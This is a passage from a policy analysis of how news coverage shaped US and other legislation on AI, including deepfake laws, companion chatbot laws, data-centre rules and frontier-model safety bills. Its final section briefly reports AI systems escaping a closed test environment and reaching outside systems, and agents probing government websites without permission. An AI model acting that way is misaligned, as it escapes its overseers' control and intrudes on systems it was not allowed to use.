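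*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) analysed 150 AI-related congressional bills from 2023 and 2024. Heonuk Ha, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said on the Niskanen Center's podcast *Making AI policy* (2025) that he found 204 between 2021 and 2024. He mainly followed criteria from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute. These cover bills that limit or evaluate AI, require transparency or oversight, protect consumers, set rules for data, or direct agencies to use or study AI.

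The table adds the state totals for 2025 and 2026 given earlier.

| Counter | What was counted | Period | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parinandi and colleagues | State AI bills in the National Conference of State Legislatures database | 2018 to August 2022 | 181 | 27 |
| VCU | AI-related state bills | 2019–2024 | Nearly 900 | 142 |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | State AI bills | 2025 | More than 1,000 | Roughly 100 |
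| Stanford HAI | State laws with "artificial intelligence" in the final text | 2025 | – | 150 |
| Brennen | State AI laws | 2025 | – | 159 |
| Brennen | State AI laws, excluding 28 on data centres | January to 1 July 2026 | – | 109 |
| Ha | Federal bills, mainly by Brennan Center criteria | 2021–2024 | 204 | – |
| Carvão and colleagues | AI-related federal bills | 2023–2024 | 150 | – |

About 15 per cent of the bills in the first row became law, and about 16 per cent of those in the second. The similarity suggests that the surge in state bills up to 2024 was not mainly symbolic, since the share that passed should then have fallen. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap and the two counts use different definitions.

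Some trackers deliberately leave out whole categories of bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers only private-sector use of AI, so it would exclude a bill about police use of facial recognition. Others divide bills by subject. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* lists 22 bills on government use with 4 signed into law, 13 on employment with 6 signed, and 12 on health with 2 signed. A study that used only the total would not show that employment bills were signed at a much higher rate than those on government use or health, although the numbers are small.

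Hearings are harder to compare over time. Stanford HAI counts witnesses in Congress rather than hearings, so one hearing with eight witnesses adds more to its figures than two hearings with three each. The figures jumped in 2023, but news coverage and state bills jumped in the same period. A researcher with only national totals has in effect one large jump to study, and almost anything that changed in late 2022 or early 2023 would seem to explain it.

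### Parties, the economy and state capacity

Parinandi and colleagues compared the 50 states up to 2022 and found that legislatures introduced and passed fewer AI bills when unemployment and inflation were higher. They suggest that voters see AI as a threat to jobs, so lawmakers avoid being associated with it when the economy is weak.

The result could have other explanations. The study used the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so its apparent effect could come from anything else that changed nationally over those years, including news coverage of AI. Unemployment differs between states, but it rose sharply in every state in 2020, when the pandemic forced many legislatures to suspend or shorten their sessions.

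Party control had a modest effect at most. States where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to pass AI laws, but the result fell short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.1), and no similar pattern appeared for introducing bills. States with a higher vote for Donald Trump introduced fewer AI bills. Four other factors made no significant difference: the governor's party, the legislature's average ideology, its professionalism (a standard measure of its capacity), and whether a neighbouring state had already acted.

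Party mattered more in individual votes. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection bills, such as bans on algorithmic discrimination. Bills to promote economic development did not clearly divide the parties. AI votes overall became more partisan between 2019 and 2022, and by 2022 they split the parties more than the average vote on other subjects.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff offer an explanation for this change in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2 per cent of those they contacted, and studied debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. At first, neither party had a settled position on AI, so supporters of a bill could present it as a matter of insurance or employment and avoid subjects that already divided the parties. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to those subjects,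 lobbying grew more organised, and bills moved from setting up study groups to imposing rules. By 2023 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, data from 43 states showed the familiar division, with Republicans tending to favour minimal regulation and Democrats favouring more active rules with ethical safeguards.

Democrats sponsored about 70 per cent of the 204 congressional bills in Ha's study. He used software to group the bills by the words in their summaries and found five themes: technology and innovation, government operations and online content, research and education, data governance, and healthcare. Democrats gave more attention to education and public welfare, while Republicans gave more to national security and defence. Democratic bills also described AI more positively.

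The scoring method makes that last finding less surprising. The software counted positive and negative words in each summary, so a bill to fund AI in hospitals would probably score as positive and a bill to prevent harm as negative, even if the same member wrote both. Ha acknowledges that summaries of 50 to 100 words can leave out important details, and that naming the themes involved his own judgement.

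Organised interests may also influence legislators. On the same podcast, Parinandi said he thought that consumer groups had driven the consumer protection laws and that large technology companies had driven the laws on economic development. He also said that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem" rather than as a threat of extinction or mass unemployment, and attributed this to companies that saw AI as an opportunity for profit. These are his impressions, which his study did not test. But lobbying could make news coverage seem more influential than it is, because a group that wants a bill will often approach reporters and legislators at the same time.

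### Safety, innovation and competition with China

Members of Congress were interested in technological competition well before ChatGPT. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the competition frame rose from about zero in 2017 to about 25 per cent in 2019. A turn towards China after 2023 would therefore have revived or strengthened an existing theme.

The titles of two Senate hearings illustrate how the emphasis could shift. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023 at "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence", and to the Commerce Committee in May 2025 at "Winning the AI Race". The difference may partly reflect the committees' responsibilities, since commerce committees are usually more interested in industry. The Senate had also passed from Democratic to Republican control in January 2025, which changed who chose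 the subjects and titles of hearings.

A fair comparison would classify all the hearings, or at least follow the same committees over time. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for parliamentary debates, comparing how politicians in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland framed AI between 2014 and 2024. The study ends before the changes of 2025 and 2026.

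Federal policy moved in the same direction as the hearing titles. Jacobson and colleagues point to the renaming of the government's AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus* that the White House released a framework in March 2026 for a national standard that would override state AI laws and be "minimally burdensome" to companies. Two earlier attempts to override state laws through Congress had failed, so the legislature had not fully accepted the policy that accompanied the change in emphasis.

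There is little sign that news coverage caused Congress's interest in competition. In Schiff's results, the relationship between the *Times* and Congress was weakest for the competition frame. He suggests that members may rely on military and foreign policy experts for this subject. In the experiment with state legislators, however, a story about competition with China was among those that attracted their attention. Coverage might interest a state legislator without access to intelligence briefings but have little effect on a senator who has it.

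### A test linking coverage to bills and hearings

None of the main results above answers the question directly. Schiff used tweets as the outcome, Parinandi and colleagues did not include news coverage as a predictor, and Ha described federal bills without trying to explain their timing. A better test would compare several AI risks over many months to see whether a rise in coverage of one risk leads to more bills on that risk in particular.

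Researchers would first sort both articles and bills into the same categories, such as sexual deepfakes, companion chatbots, biased decisions, job losses, data centres, biological weapons and loss of control. Let B be the number of bills introduced on risk r in month t, and C the number of relevant articles. The model could then be:

Bᵣₜ = αᵣ + γₜ + ρBᵣₜ₋₁ + β₁Cᵣₜ₋₁ + β₂Cᵣₜ₋₂ + β₃Cᵣₜ₋₃ + δEᵣₜ + εᵣₜ

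The term αᵣ accounts for some risks consistently attracting more bills than others. The term γₜ captures anything that affects every risk equally in a given month, such as the release of ChatGPT or a legislative recess. The coefficient ρ measures how strongly the number of bills on a risk last month predicts the number this month. E is the number of serious incidents involving the risk in the previous three months, and ε is what the model doesn't explain.

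The β coefficients measure the effect of coverage in each of the three previous months. Suppose β₁ is 0.05, β₂ is 0.03, β₃ is zero and ρ is 0.2, and newspapers publish 40 extra articles about companion chatbots in March. The model predicts 2 extra bills in April and 1.6 in May. Of those 1.6, 1.2 come from the March articles and 0.4 from the carryover of April's extra bills. If coverage of every risk had risen by 40 articles, γₜ would have absorbed the change and the model would have attributed none of it to coverage. The test is therefore cautious, because it excludes any effect that coverage has on interest in AI as a whole.

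Incident counts need to come from sources other than the news, because a count based on news reports would measure coverage again. This rules out the OECD's incident records, which are drawn from news reports. Court filings, police records and complaints to regulators would be better. These exist for chatbots and deepfakes, but there are hardly any for risks that have not yet caused harm.

Two further checks would help show whether coverage leads to bills or bills lead to coverage. Researchers could add next month's coverage to the equation. If future articles predict this month's bills as well as past articles do, the bills are probably generating the news, or both are responding to the same thing. Researchers could also test whether bills predict later coverage.

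Even then, coverage and legislation could share a cause, such as a campaign that persuades reporters in March and legislators in April. The method that Eisensee and Strömberg used to study disaster relief could help address this problem. Some AI incidents become public on a quiet news day and others on the day of a major election or earthquake. If similar incidents lead to fewer bills when unrelated news reduces their coverage, the coverage is probably responsible for the difference. The comparison has to measure competing news on the day of each incident, because γₜ would remove any monthly measure that was the same for every risk.

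The data are seriously limited. Seven risks over four years give 336 monthly observations but only seven separate histories, so one unusual risk could dominate the result. Adding state legislatures would provide many more histories, but researchers would have to measure local coverage and account for each state's calendar. Texas, for example, holds a regular session only every other year, so its lawmakers may respond to a scandal many months after the coverage has ended, and three monthly lags would be too few to capture that response. Legislators also copy bills from one another, so a model bill introduced in 20 states should not count as 20 independent responses to the news.

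Software can do much of the sorting. ACLU (2026) used topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they share, to identify themes in AI bills across the United States. It also recommends that researchers and legislative staff agree on standard formats for bills to make them easier for computers to analyse. Someone would still need to check a sample by hand, for the reasons Schiff's word lists illustrate.

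Researchers should run the equation separately for bills, hearings and enacted laws. If coverage predicts hearings but not laws, that would fit the older finding that the press influences symbolic responses more than substantive ones. They could also allow the β coefficients to differ between near-term harms and catastrophic risks. If 40 articles about deepfakes lead to several bills and 40 about loss of control lead to none, the amount of coverage cannot fully explain the difference.

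## How deepfakes, chatbots and data centres became subjects of legislation

No study has yet matched coverage of each AI risk to the bills on that risk, but the history of individual laws can show whether the coverage or the bill came first. Legislators had already drafted bills on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots when the best-known stories about them broke, so the coverage mostly helped existing proposals gain support. The order is harder to establish for data centres, because many voters experienced the problem in their own towns.

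### Deepfake bills before the Taylor Swift images

Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, the first of its kind according to Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019). State legislators got further. Most states already had laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and in 2019 Virginia added deepfakes to its law. MultiState's legislative tracker, *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026), also lists early laws in California, Hawaii and Georgia, and laws in five more states in 2023.

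Congressman Joe Morelle introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act on 20 December 2022 (ProPublica, *H.R.9631*, 2022), two weeks before that Congress ended. He reintroduced it in May 2023. LegiScan's *US HB3106* (2023) lists 55 Democratic sponsors and 4 Republicans. Republicans controlled the House, and the bill never left the Judiciary Committee.

In October 2023, Francesca Mani, a 15-year-old in New Jersey, and Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, each learned that classmates had used AI to make fake nude images of her. On 16 January 2024, Mani joined Congressman Joe Morelle to promote his bill against deepfake pornography. "Let's not wait for the next mass incident to make the news," Morelle said in his office's release, *Congressman Joe Morelle Takes Action to End AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2024).

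About a week later, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 47 million views, according to Sarnoff's (2024) ABC News article, *Taylor Swift and No AI Fraud Act*. Morelle's spokesperson told ABC that the office hoped the news would build support for his bill. The coverage reached Congress, where Sarnoff's article is in the record of a House hearing dated 2 February. By then, members of both parties had introduced another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which Time noted came nearly a week after the images.

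Three of the five federal bills below existed before the Swift images.

| Federal bill | Introduced | Main provision | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasse's bill | December 2018 | Makes malicious deepfakes a crime | Did not become law |
| Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act | December 2022, again in May 2023 | Makes sharing the images a crime and lets victims sue | Did not become law |
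| No AI FRAUD Act | 10 January 2024 | Gives people control over AI copies of their face and voice | Did not become law |
| DEFIANCE Act | 30 January 2024 | Lets victims sue | Passed the Senate twice, stalled in the House |
| Take It Down Act | June 2024 | Makes publishing the images a crime and requires platforms to remove them | Became law in May 2025 |

The Swift coverage did not produce a federal law in 2024, but 22 states passed 29 laws on explicit deepfakes that year. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) found a surge in state deepfake bills of all kinds. But MultiState dates the acceleration to 2023, and the school cases had also made news before most legislatures met in 2024. It is impossible to say how much of the increase the Swift images caused.

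### How the Take It Down Act passed

The one federal law began when Elliston Berry's mother, Anna, contacted the office of her senator, Ted Cruz, after her daughter's school and the social media platforms failed to help. Cruz's staff then drafted the bill (Chow, 2025, *Inside the First Major U.S. Bill Tackling AI Harms—and Deepfake Abuse*). Berry and Mani both testified at a hearing that Cruz organised in Texas in June 2024. They also spent hours talking to congressional offices and reporters, so the bill's supporters generated some of the coverage themselves.

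Despite widespread agreement on Cruz's bill, it failed to pass in December 2024, when lawmakers put it into a larger spending deal that collapsed after Elon Musk and Donald Trump urged members to reject the deal. The following month Cruz became chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which gave him much more control over what the Senate took up. His staff also won over Meta and Snapchat. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, said the companies were comfortable with it because it did not change Section 230, the law that protects platforms from civil liability for what their users post. The bill relied instead on the Federal Trade Commission's existing power to punish unfair and deceptive business practices.

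The Senate passed the bill unanimously in February 2025. A few weeks later, Melania Trump held a press conference with Berry, Mani and other victims. The House passed the bill on 28 April by 409 votes to 2. A spokesperson for Cruz told Chow that the hardest part of passing such bills is getting floor time, and credited the First Lady with securing it.

The House vote came fifteen months after the Swift images. When Trump signed the law, Cruz thanked four advocates by name, including Berry and Mani but not Swift, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Swift's case probably made the subject familiar to members who had never heard of Morelle's bill, but a mother's request and support from a committee chair and the First Lady explain the law's progress better than that week of headlines.

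Twelve organisations, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned that people could use the law to suppress lawful speech. Democrats on a House committee warned that the Federal Trade Commission, which the Trump administration had weakened, might not keep up with complaints. If they were right, the law could turn out to be partly symbolic, even though it counts as a substantive response on paper.

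### The Grok scandal and laws waiting to be used

In early January 2026, people used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexual images of women and children and share them on X. On 13 January the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) described the vote as a response to the uproar. Senators could act within days because they had passed the same proposal before, as Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* pointed out.

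The British government also had a law ready. In 2025, Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent, but ministers had not brought the offence into force. On 12 January, Kendall promised to do so that week in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026). She also confirmed plans to outlaw "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, through a bill already before Parliament. Three days later, Davies-Jones, the minister for victims, signed the necessary regulations. *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (Davies-Jones, 2026) cited "intense public concern". The offence took effect on 6 February, a little later than Kendall's statement implied. Public anger evidently affected when the offence came into force, but MPs had approved it months earlier.

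The European Union added a ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes to a package meant to simplify the AI Act and other digital rules. The European Commission had proposed the package in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators agreed to include the ban, following what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called global outrage over Grok. The European Parliament's *AI Act* records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. Because the package was already under consideration, supporters of a ban did not have to wait for a new proposal.

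Walgrave and Van Aelst expected fast substantive action to be rare, but the British and European cases suggest that it becomes easier when the legal text, or at least a suitable bill, already exists. Nearly all American states had laws on sexual deepfakes before the Grok scandal could have prompted them. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 32 states with such laws in January 2025 and 45 that July. Its *Deepfake policy in the United States* (2026) counted 46 by 9 January 2026.

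The DEFIANCE Act stalled in the House despite a celebrity's support, a global scandal and a unanimous Senate vote. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went back to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to ask for a vote, ten months after her first appeal. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a claim that Republican leaders were holding the bill to deny a success to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its House sponsor and a possible presidential candidate, but the claim came from anonymous sources and is thin evidence of motive.

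### Companion chatbots and teenagers' suicides

California's chatbot bill, SB 243, came after one widely reported suicide and before another that became even better known, so whether the bill preceded the news depends on which story counts as the beginning. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over her teenage son's suicide. State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide that April. His parents later sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

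That summer, news stories described internal Meta documents that reportedly showed the company's chatbot having "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* says SB 243, California's chatbot safety bill, gained more public attention after these stories. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 and spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people, according to CTV News' *California enacts first US law requiring AI chatbot safety measures*.

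Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that Raine's parents and other campaigners had spent weeks urging Newsom to sign AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Newsom vetoed it. SB 243, which became law instead, requires less of companies. They must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content, and remind minors every three hours that they are talking to software. The news coverage may have helped California pass a chatbot law, but it did not let the bereaved families decide what the law required.

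Newsom had promised to work on a further bill. In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure, but they halted it after other child safety groups objected to bypassing the legislature. Legislators then used the measure's framework as a starting point for SB 1119, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). OpenAI, which had been accused in one of the best-known chatbot lawsuits, therefore helped write an early version of the rules.

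Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026 (FastDemocracy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Its supporters named it Adam's Law after Raine. The Senate passed it by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed it on 10 September. The law requires companies to undergo independent audits, notify parents about some risks of self-harm, and set limits on children's use that only a parent can change. It also lets families sue over certain violations.

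The committee's analysis is a small example of how news reaches legislators. It cites a *New York Times* article to explain why chatbots make false statements, alongside a Stanford study of flattery by chatbots and a letter from 42 state attorneys general. Staff used journalism as a source of technical information as well as a reason for concern. As Melenhorst warned, such references do not show that the news changed anyone's mind.

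Congress followed a similar path but did not get as far. In September 2025 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard testimony from bereaved parents, including Raine's father. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act the next month. It would ban AI companions for minors and make companies criminally liable if their chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to self-harm. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Hawley called the bill the Senate's response to chatbot suicide cases. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0 at the end of April 2026 while parents watched, according to a release from Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

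The sequence of lawsuits, hearing and bill fits the idea that reported harm drives legislation. But the families produced much of the news themselves by suing and testifying, and they also spoke to senators directly. Without news coverage, the families' case would have been weaker, but senators would still have heard it.

Disagreement between the House and Senate then slowed progress. Nearly everyone involved agreed that children needed protection online, but not on who should be liable. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) traced the dispute to whether social media companies should have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In August a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, some of them on chatbots, that conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Several senators had called the House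 package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

### Data centres and the voters who live near them

Local news about data centres usually concerns electricity bills, water supplies or a proposed site. Residents can also learn about a project from a planning notice, a neighbour or construction noise, so coverage may have mattered less for data centres than for chatbots.

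Even so, a household cannot tell from a higher electricity bill what caused the increase. The cause could be fuel prices, storm repairs or a new data centre. Reporters, campaigners and politicians supply the explanation. People may therefore be angry about the bill first, and then direct that anger at a particular company or project because of the coverage.

State legislators had passed 28 data-centre laws by 1 July 2026, by Brennen's count. On 21 September, Newsom signed seven more, which regulate the facilities' use of energy and water (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). His office presented them as giving communities more control. Nobody appears to have compared the dates of local news stories, residents' protests and these bills closely enough to establish which came first.

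Some voters restricted data centres directly, through ballot measures. In November 2026, these measures "overwhelmingly passed" around the country, according to *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026). Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor of Texas and Annie Andrews a Senate seat in South Carolina after both campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres. Marwick calls data centres the industry's "Achilles heel" because they give people a visible target for their opposition.

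Exit polls suggest voters well beyond the affected towns cared about the issue. Hendrix (2026), in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*, reports an NBC poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. In a CBS poll, substantial majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed building a data centre in their community.

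The NBC question combined AI and data centres, so a voter worried about jobs or extinction could have given the same answer as one worried about water. NBC also asked about the subject directly, which tends to make an issue look more important than an open-ended question would. Voters had other reasons for their choices, including the cost of living and the war on Iran. The CBS result is easier to interpret, but it does not show whether people formed their views from experience, local reporting or national campaigns.

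Most voters do not live beside a data centre, so news and campaigns probably contributed to such large majorities. A better test would compare towns facing similar projects, some with a local newspaper and some without. If opposition was equally early and equally strong in both, local reporting probably had little effect. If towns with newspapers organised sooner, the press may have helped to turn scattered complaints into a political demand. Researchers would have to allow for other differences, because towns that can support a newspaper are often richer.

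### Why similar bills had different results

Comparing bills on the same harm is useful because they had similar news coverage. The Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act both had sympathetic victims, sponsors from both parties and unanimous support in the Senate. Only the Take It Down Act had a committee chair and the First Lady pressing the House for a vote. This suggests that access to a willing venue helps explain why only that bill became law, although the remedies also differed. The Take It Down Act punishes offenders and requires platforms to remove images, while the DEFIANCE Act would allow private lawsuits.

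Bipartisan sponsorship also seems to have helped. Morelle's bill, like Cruz's, made sharing sexual deepfakes a crime, but almost all of its sponsors belonged to the House minority. Cruz, whose party controlled the Senate by 2025, worked with Democrats such as Amy Klobuchar.

Legislation is easier to draft and defend when it uses a familiar remedy. Virginia extended a revenge-porn law, and Cruz's staff used an existing agency's powers. California's first chatbot law, which relied mainly on warnings and safety procedures, passed in the same session in which Newsom rejected tighter limits on the chatbots themselves. Chatbot and deepfake cases also have a fairly clear culprit, such as the person who made an image, the platform that kept it online or the company that ran the chatbot.

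Having a named victim in each case helped Berry, Mani and the Raines gain a hearing. Data-centre laws passed without a famous victim, in an area where millions of people who pay electricity bills can put pressure on legislators. A named victim is also not enough on its own. The wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff became well known but did not prompt a comparable federal law.

These comparisons involve only a handful of bills, and the three subjects attract attention because they led to legislation. Any feature they share can look like a cause of their success, even if failed proposals had it too.

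### Job loss and algorithmic discrimination

Heavy coverage of some other near-term harms has had much less effect on federal law. American articles in the six-country news study often reported discrimination and socioeconomic harms, but Congress has passed no general law to prevent algorithmic discrimination or job losses from AI.

A shortage of proposals cannot explain this. Members of Congress first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, a few months after Sasse's deepfake bill. The act would require companies to assess the effects of automated decisions. Members have reintroduced it several times, but it has not passed.

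Victims of algorithmic discrimination are harder to find than victims of deepfakes. A girl whose classmates share a fake image of her knows what has happened, but a rejected job applicant cannot see how the software treated other applicants. Proving discrimination can require records on thousands of people. The employer, the software supplier and the company that provided the data can also each blame the others.

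The remedy for algorithmic discrimination is also more contentious. Existing civil rights laws already forbid much discrimination in hiring and housing, so new bills tend to require audits or disclosure. These requirements would apply to many employers, lenders and landlords as well as AI companies, which gives more businesses a reason to object. The parties may also disagree about what the problem is, since right-leaning and left-leaning outlets use "discrimination" for opposite complaints.

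The European Union package that banned nudification tools also postponed the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027. Legislators said companies and regulators needed more time to prepare technical standards. Complexity may explain some of the difference between the two responses, because a ban on one offensive product needs fewer standards than a system for judging thousands of different uses.

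Job loss is harder still to legislate against, because replacing a worker with a machine is usually lawful and employers can give several reasons for a redundancy. Serious remedies, such as retraining or income support, cost public money. California's legislature was sympathetic but had only partial success. On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which stops employers from leaving decisions on discipline and dismissal to AI alone. Employers can comply by having a manager review each decision. He vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' ability to replace mental health workers with AI.

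## How warnings of catastrophe fared in legislatures

Warnings that AI could wipe out humanity became major news twice, in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk after either surge. The European Union added binding rules on powerful models to a law it was already negotiating in 2023. California enacted a safety law in September 2025, when the subject seems to have been much less prominent.

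### The spring of 2023

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. On 1 May *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

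Sam Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May, after the pause letter and Hinton's departure but before the extinction statement, so only the first two could have influenced the hearing. Altman suggested that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and withdraw licences from companies that broke safety rules. Senators also asked him about elections, copyright and jobs. ChatGPT was less than six months old and already had a huge audience, so the subcommittee had a reason to call him even without warnings of extinction.

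Congress went on to discuss AI much more but enacted no limits on frontier models. It heard from far more witnesses on AI in 2023 than in 2022, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan in which they proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence and left most decisions about safety rules to committees.

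The White House moved faster because it could act without Congress. In July 2023 seven companies promised President Biden that they would test their models before release, among other voluntary commitments. In October he ordered developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

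The hearing may have had a slower effect. Senators Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a licensing system that September, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill on testing advanced AI. If the warnings of 2023 contributed to the bill, a study that looked for new bills within three months of a rise in coverage would have missed the connection.

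### Britain and the European Union

The British government published its plan for AI on 29 March 2023, the same week the pause letter became news. It intended to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law for the time being. Within a month ministers promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. In November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an institute to test frontier models.

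Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes this change to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. But ministers had many other reasons to take up the subject. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that May and wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety. The case is good evidence that the idea of an existential threat affected policy, but it does not show how much of the idea's influence came through the press.

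The warnings had reached the government's agenda without producing a law, and Parliament had little part in the change. Ministers could set up an institute and host a summit without legislation, and Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate.

Legislators in Brussels already had a suitable bill. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules according to how people used AI, for example in hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. EU governments had started to discuss such rules in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the act, including its two lead negotiators, replied to the pause letter with their own open letter. They thought some of the pause letter's claims were alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised to use the act to set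 rules for very powerful AI. In June the Parliament added obligations for foundation models to its version of the act.

In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding obligations, partly out of concern for European start-ups. Negotiators reached a compromise in December that requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation about them, with some exceptions for open models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These obligations took effect in August 2025.

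The parliamentarians' letter is unusually direct evidence because it shows legislators responding to a specific warning while drafting a law. But the idea of regulating general-purpose models was already being discussed in 2022, before the warning, and ChatGPT's success would have made it more urgent anyway. The warnings probably strengthened rules that the EU would have written in some form without them.

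### California's two attempts

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut down their models, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

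The bill became a national story. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress from California opposed it. Both chambers passed it by large majorities in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than the risks of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

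Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report of June 2025 recommended more transparency from developers. Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow many of the report's recommendations. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a means of shutting models down. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

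No one seems to have counted news stories about extinction around the time Newsom vetoed the earlier bill or signed SB 53. But the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote in March 2026 as though the public had stopped discussing the subject, so a surge of coverage is unlikely to explain why SB 53 succeeded. Its weaker requirements and the governor's own expert report are better explanations. Coverage may still have helped indirectly, because the well-publicised veto put Newsom under pressure to propose an alternative.

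California also went further on 9 September, the day after the 2026 surge began. According to Lau and colleagues, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that day, creating systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The surge could not have influenced the legislature's votes on these bills, because the session had ended on 31 August, before the resignation that dominated the news in the week of the signing.

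### September 2026

The second surge followed real incidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, and over the summer the public paid more attention to what AI could do to computer security. In August, House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the heads of AI companies to testify, according to Stan's *Action, not vacation* (2026).

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic broke on 8 September. The next day Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a security test. OpenAI and Google made further disclosures that month, and Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had accessed or probed US and Australian government websites without permission. Public concern shifted from cybersecurity to whether people could keep control of AI.

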